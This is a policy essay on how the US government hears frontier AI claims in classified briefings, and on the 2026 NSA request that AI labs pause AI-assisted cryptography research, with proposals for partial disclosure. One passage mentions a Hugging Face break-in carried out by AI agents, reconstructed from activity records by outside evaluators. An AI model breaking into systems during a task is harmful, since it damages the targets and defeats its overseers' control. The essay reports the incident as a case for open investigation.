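To test the forecast, officials would first have to define "automate AI research." They could choose 20 research problems that the company's engineers had recently solved but the system had never seen, and count how many the system solved without help. If it solved 5 in the first test, 6 three months later and 7 after six months, it would be on course to solve 9 by the end of the year. Progress might speed up, but officials would have reason to doubt the forecast well before the deadline. Unless the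 company supplied the system and the problems, and someone in government could mark the answers, officials would have to rely on the chart and the executive's word.

The claim could spread in a form that nobody can examine. A senator who heard it might tell reporters that classified briefings on AI had been alarming, but the public would not see the forecast, the definition or the evidence. The company might be more careful with investors, because a company that misleads them in its prospectus can face lawsuits. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, two leading developers are reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. If a prospectus called the timing highly uncertain while officials heard "a year", the difference would be revealing, but hardly anyone could compare the two statements.

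Things would go differently if the executive made the same forecast in an open hearing.

| | Classified briefing | Open hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the company might offer | Internal results, perhaps the unreleased system itself | Probably little beyond what it has published |
| Who can test the claim | Officials, if the company cooperates | Outside researchers, using released models |
| Who can reply | The people in the room | Competitors, academics and former employees |
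| What remains a year later | A classified memo, if anyone wrote one | A public transcript |

A classified briefing gives better evidence to fewer people. In an open hearing, an executive would protect trade secrets, play to the cameras and perhaps make the forecast too vague to be wrong, but a journalist could still check the transcript against events a year later. Nobody is responsible for doing that after a classified briefing. A year later, the officials who attended may have moved to other posts, having already spent money or restricted a competitor because of what they heard. A deliberate lie to officials is a crime in either setting, but a forecast that turns out wrong is not.

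Secrecy has delayed such a correction before. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Photographs from secret U-2 spy flights gave President Eisenhower reason to doubt this, but he would not reveal them, so voters had not seen them when John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, a secret intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at only 10 to 25.

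The Hugging Face break-in shows how much faster people can learn about an AI failure when it is investigated in the open. About six weeks after the incident, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. On the same day, independent evaluators from METR and Redwood Research published their own reconstruction, based on about 1,300 records of the agents' activity. OpenAI had invited the evaluators in, so it still chose who saw the evidence. But any specialist can now read both accounts and look for disagreements.

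### What secrecy protects

The main arguments for a secret benchmark are that adversaries could study a published one and that developers could build models just below its threshold. Both are reasonable grounds for withholding the test questions and scores, but not for preventing a start-up from reading the procedure for submitting a model or the public from knowing whether a company can appeal.

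The White House did not answer Semafor's request for its reasons. Mitchell's report mentions national security and the fact that the document was still changing. National security could justify removing some details. For example, the framework covers how the government stores unreleased models, and knowing where they are could help someone steal them. The fact that the document was still changing is a weaker reason, since agencies routinely publish draft rules and revise them. Mitchell also reports that Neil Chilson, a technology policy expert, would classify the benchmark but not the process around it.

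Confidentiality may also persuade companies to take part, because it keeps their models' failures from competitors. This is a good reason to protect individual results, at least for a time, but not to hide the rules, since the largest competitors have all read them.

### Ways to release part of the record

An unclassified summary is the simplest compromise. The five senators asked for one, and intelligence chiefs already do something similar each year when they testify to Congress about foreign threats, first in open session and then in closed session. A developer's chief executive could likewise state the forecast in public and give the evidence in private. The summary would have to include anything that could embarrass its author. A statement that "officials received a briefing on future capabilities" would be useless. Outsiders could judge both sides from a statement such as "a developer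 forecast full automation within a year, and the system solved 7 of 20 test problems at the halfway point."

Delayed release would suit forecasts particularly well. Officials who classify information must set a date or event for declassifying it, usually no more than ten years away if they cannot identify an earlier one. For a one-year forecast, they could choose the day the forecast period ends. The company would have to agree to release its own part, and officials could ask for that agreement before the briefing. An executive who knew the forecast would become public in a year would probably word it more carefully.

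Some claims will have to stay secret for longer, and the government could give outsiders clearances to argue against them. Since 2015 the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to appoint cleared lawyers from outside government, because it otherwise hears mainly from the government. A panel of cleared researchers, or the federally funded research centers that Mingyan Liu proposed, could do similar work on developers' claims. The senators asked in their letter whether independent experts may take part in the benchmarking. Such reviewers could catch technical mistakes, but the public would have to trust them too, so they should be free to publish at least how many claims they reviewed and how often they disagreed.

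Congress could make all this compulsory. The Center for American Progress wants it to hold hearings and then pass a law giving the President temporary power to restrict a model. The law would require disclosure and court review of every restriction, and might let Congress override one. The think tank calls two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts at some of this. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, told Nolan that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Civilian oversight would not by itself make a classified claim public, as CAISI's silence since June has shown, so a law would also need to specify what the agency must report and when.

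Congress could add a reporting duty to the annual defense or intelligence authorization act without passing a new AI law. It regularly uses these acts to demand reports from agencies, often in unclassified form with a classified annex. A short clause could require yearly figures on how many models the government tested, how many developers declined to take part and how often the results contradicted a company's claims.

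Congress has more immediate leverage over GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July 2026. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, companies share information through it under the liability protections of a 2015 law, which Congress has renewed only for short periods and which lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025. A senior official said at the launch that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Before each renewal, lawmakers could ask which companies take part and on what terms. The voluntary framework has no such expiry date, and the White House has not said which law it is based on.

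## The NSA and AI research on cryptography in 2026

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reportedly stopped a line of cryptography research because the NSA asked them to. Cryptography is the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and software updates. No law required anyone to announce the decision, and the public learned of it from unnamed people who talked to reporters. The case raises most of the disputes about classified channels, including how candid companies are with officials, whether officials can check what companies tell them, and who loses access when a discovery becomes secret.

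Much of this protection relies on problems that are quick to compute in one direction and far slower to reverse, as the think tank CIRSD explains. A mathematical shortcut reduces the time an attacker needs. Cryptographers may call a system weak or even broken once a shortcut exists, even if the shortcut makes no practical difference. If an attack would take a trillion years, one that is a thousand times faster still takes a billion. But shortcuts tend to improve, and no software patch can repair the mathematics, so users have to move to a system built on different mathematics. NIST has already approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography because they are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

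### From private reports to a public warning

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 6 December) that, in private conversations that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work.

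Most of the dates come from a Reuters report of the same day, which Geo News also published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of its two unnamed sources said Anthropic's research had been on hold since October. Google's research nearly stopped in November, and on 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI had recently paused too. VandeHei could not tell whether every company had complied, but the Reuters sources said all three had.

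On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had requested the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency also wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA, according to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026).

On 2 December the NSA publicly told the owners of systems that handle national security information to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and it called these, together with the existing concern about quantum computers, a "significant threat". It named no company or algorithm. On the same day the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The two statements could both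 be true, because a danger can be serious in the long run without being urgent, but readers had no details with which to reconcile them.

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) wrote in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how severe the threat was. Cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, fell sharply. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

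In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and consulted officials on "what to disclose and when". The companies did not announce a pause or mention the one that the New York Times had described two days earlier. However, they cited an argument by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that someone had asked them to slow down.

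### The rules that the NSA is weighing

The NSA has shown the companies proposed rules, according to the sources who spoke to Reuters. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need a security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant finding first. Developers would also have to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA envisions formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Officials generally cannot classify research that a company does at its own expense, so they would probably need the companies' agreement.

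A clearance requirement could stop the work for months. If an employer requested a Top Secret clearance for a cryptographer on 6 December 2026, and the case took the spring average of 243 days, approval would come in August 2027. Temporary approvals could shorten the wait for some people. The requirement would also be unusual, because officials have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

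The first-look rule would require what Anthropic and OpenAI say they already do, but its effect would depend heavily on how companies interpret "significant". An engineer who finds that a model speeds up one step of a known attack by 5 percent may think the result too minor to report. An NSA mathematician who knows a secret technique for another step might see that the combination is dangerous, but cannot ask about a result that never reached the agency. Requiring companies to report any speed-up above a stated size would leave them less discretion. Neither Reuters nor Axios mentions a limit on how long the NSA could hold a finding before warning the people who need to repair their systems.

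In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were increasing safeguards to keep both commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But people also test cryptographic systems by trying to break them, as the companies point out. A bank's security team that asks a model to look for flaws in its payment system is making much the same request as a thief. A filter that blocks both does more harm to the bank, because the thief can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

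### Models rejected out of public view

Beyond cryptography, VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. He gave no names, dates or reasons, and did not attribute the claim to anyone.

Some of these cases may already be public. In June the Commerce Department cut off access to two Anthropic models, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. If there were other cases, VandeHei's account is the first public sign that private government scrutiny regularly changes what companies release. Supporters of the channels could fairly call that a success, since an official who rejects a model is presumably no longer relying on the developer's assurance that it is ready.

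Because the June 2026 order is voluntary, an official who "rejects" a model can only ask the company to hold it back. But after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, few companies would feel sure they could refuse, so the review could work as the licensing system that critics such as Dean Ball feared.

VandeHei calls the arrangement "smart, proactive thinking". Outsiders cannot judge whether he is right. The models may have been dangerous, or a tester may have misread a result. Either way, the developer has a reason to keep quiet, because customers might avoid a product that had failed a government review.

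### Earlier disputes over cryptography

The NSA has tried to control this field before. Landau (2024), in *End-to-End Encryption Is a Critical National Security Tool*, describes a government fight against widespread encryption that ran from the 1970s to the late 1990s. As CIRSD recounts, the security agencies had been the ones doing cryptographic research, and they expected to keep the field to themselves after computer scientists at Stanford and MIT developed public-key cryptography in the mid-1970s. (Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key.)

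| Dispute | What officials did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy orders, 1978 | At the NSA's request, the patent office ordered a professor and a group of private inventors to keep their encryption devices secret | After protests, the office lifted both orders within months |
| Voluntary review, 1981 | A panel that included academics and an NSA official asked researchers to send papers to the agency before publication; authors could ignore its advice | Some researchers took part and others did not, and the practice faded as the field grew |
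| Clipper chip, 1993 | The government promoted an encryption chip whose keys officials could obtain with legal authority | A researcher found a flaw in 1994, few customers wanted the chip, and officials dropped it |
| Export controls, 1990s | The government treated strong encryption as a weapon and let companies freely export only weak versions | Judges questioned the rules, foreign competitors sold strong products, and the Commerce Department relaxed most of the controls in January 2000 |

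The exported versions were very weak. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by one of them in eight days. In 2015, after the rule had ended, researchers found that attackers could still make many websites use the old export-grade keys.

CSIS's *The Crypto Wars Are Over* gives more of the government's side. Agencies in the 1990s disliked true back doors, meaning deliberate hidden weaknesses, because they feared that opponents such as Russia would find them. The same concern applies to a natural weakness that an agency knows about and leaves in place.

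An older case shows that secrecy can work for a long time, in this instance about 15 years. In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, which banks and governments used for decades. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed in 1994 that the team had known of a powerful general method of attack, strengthened the cipher against it, and kept the method secret after discussions with the NSA. Outside researchers did not publish the method until around 1990.

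But few people outside government worked on cryptography in the 1970s, and they had no AI to help them. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses within a few months of each other. If two companies in the same country can do that, a third company elsewhere probably can too.

Resistance has also been weaker in 2026 than in 1978, when professors who wanted to publish complained loudly after officials stopped them. The leading developers prefer to keep their best methods private anyway, so the NSA needed to persuade only a few companies, all of which have other business with the government.

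### Time for repairs and the risk of rediscovery

The main argument for secrecy is that repairs take time. Some devices use cryptography that is hard to change, and the NSA warned that organizations may have to replace the hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. A hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff will need longer. If the companies published a usable attack, criminals could use it against anyone who had not yet upgraded.

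Delay also protects messages that foreign agencies have already recorded. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. Upgrading the encryption protects future messages, but recorded ones stay private only until the agencies holding them learn how to break the old encryption.

These reasons support keeping the findings secret, but the NSA reportedly also asked for a pause in the research. The case for a pause depends mainly on the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, and the companies are responsible for their own security. A pause would leave fewer results to steal, but it would offer less protection if a thief took the model, because the thief could use it to continue the research.

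According to Reuters, Sam Altman of OpenAI called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" on a podcast broadcast on 6 December and agreed that officials should decide who sees what and when. One day earlier, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in citing Goldwasser to argue against slowing such research. The two positions are compatible, because a company can accept that the decision belongs to the government and still think the government is deciding badly.

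Goldwasser argued in Fortune that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay within one country or a few companies. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, made the same point to Reuters, saying "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

Whether they are right depends on how far behind foreign researchers are. One Reuters source said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If so, a Chinese developer that kept working through the pause could have closed about two-thirds of the gap. That estimate is for models in general, though, and a company may be further behind or ahead in a specialized branch of mathematics. If a Chinese team would find a weakness by itself in three months, protecting the American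 result from theft gains three months at most, and many organizations need years to upgrade.

A pause also hurts defenders. Researchers who stop looking for weaknesses cannot warn anyone about the next one, and the most capable American models are not being used to check new systems while many organizations are choosing them. The Reuters sources described frustration about this among AI researchers and cryptographers.

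The clearance rule would affect foreign staff most. One source told Reuters that officials could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it. The companies would have to seek exemptions or give the research only to Americans. In a similar case in 1987, the US patent office, acting for the Army, imposed a secrecy order on an invention by three Israeli scientists. They had already lectured about it in several countries, and the office withdrew the order within weeks. Such an order can stop researchers from improving their work, even though they still know what they discovered.

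### An agency that protects and breaks codes

The NSA defends American secrets and reads foreign ones, and a weakness in widely used cryptography matters to both jobs. The agency can disclose the weakness so that people can repair their systems, but lose a way to spy, or it can stay silent and read foreign messages until someone else finds it. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports Soghoian's complaint to Reuters that outsiders can never tell which half of the agency, "the sword or the shield", is in charge.

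The NSA's past gives reasons for both trust and suspicion. It let IBM strengthen the Data Encryption Standard against a secret method of attack. But a Senate committee found in 1978 that it had also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key. In 2013, NIST advised people to stop using a standard for generating random numbers after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built a weakness into it.

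According to VandeHei, the NSA warned the public in 2026 sooner than the companies expected. An agency interested only in spying would have had good reason to wait. The first-look rule would still give the NSA a period in which it knew of a weakness and the public did not.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses the companies reported. Only people with access to classified information can answer. If the NSA did know, he argues, an earlier warning could have spared the country a rushed and expensive upgrade. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws it discovers. Soghoian thinks this process is biased towards secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people outside the security agencies to take part in these decisions.

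What the private reports achieved also depends on whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it didn't, the companies gave it knowledge that its own mathematicians lacked. If it did, it mainly learned that commercial models could now find them and that other countries' models might soon do the same.

### What officials learned and what they could not see

Officials heard of the weaknesses before the public because the companies reported them voluntarily. Supporters of the channels had predicted that companies would tell officials in private what they would not publish, and in this case the companies did. Anthropic kept cooperating with the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, even while it was fighting the Pentagon in court.

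Cryptography is also the field in which the NSA least needs to trust a company. A model's overall ability is hard to measure, but the NSA can check every step of a mathematical argument without the company's help, as long as the company hands over the whole argument. The agency is reputed to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country.

The NSA learned of the findings that Anthropic and OpenAI considered worth reporting, when the companies chose to report them, and officials cannot check what was left out. Both companies wrote that they told the government "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot tell whether this took two days or two months. Officials would also have trouble finding out how many other problems a model had nearly solved, or how much more computing power it would need to solve them.

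The NSA and its partners relied partly on the companies even for their public reassurance. They described their finding of no immediate and widespread threat as an assessment made "in consultation with these technology companies". Consulting the companies was sensible, because they made the discoveries and know best how much work an attack would take. But a developer may want to calm worried customers or impress officials with its model, and the public cannot see how much of the assessment the NSA reached by itself.

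The pause could leave officials knowing less. If developers stop exploring what their models can do in cryptography, they will have no new results to report, and the NSA will have to run the models itself or wait for news from abroad. The small coordinated team that the New York Times described might work better for the agency. NSA staff who worked alongside the company's researchers would also see failed attempts and half-finished ideas, and could judge for themselves what the next model might do. But outsiders would be unable to correct the team's mistakes.

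The same week, on 30 November, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers examined it within days and found it interesting but no threat to systems in use. Outsiders could not examine the secret findings and had to guess at them. Soghoian wrote that, as he understood it, the people who knew the details had sworn secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. Academic cryptographers stayed largely silent.

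A usable attack should stay secret while people repair their systems, but the record of who knew about it, and when, can be published sooner. The companies and the NSA could each record when they learned of every weakness, seal those records, and publish them once the most important systems have switched to safer cryptography. Readers could then compare the dates to see how promptly the companies acted and whether the NSA already knew.
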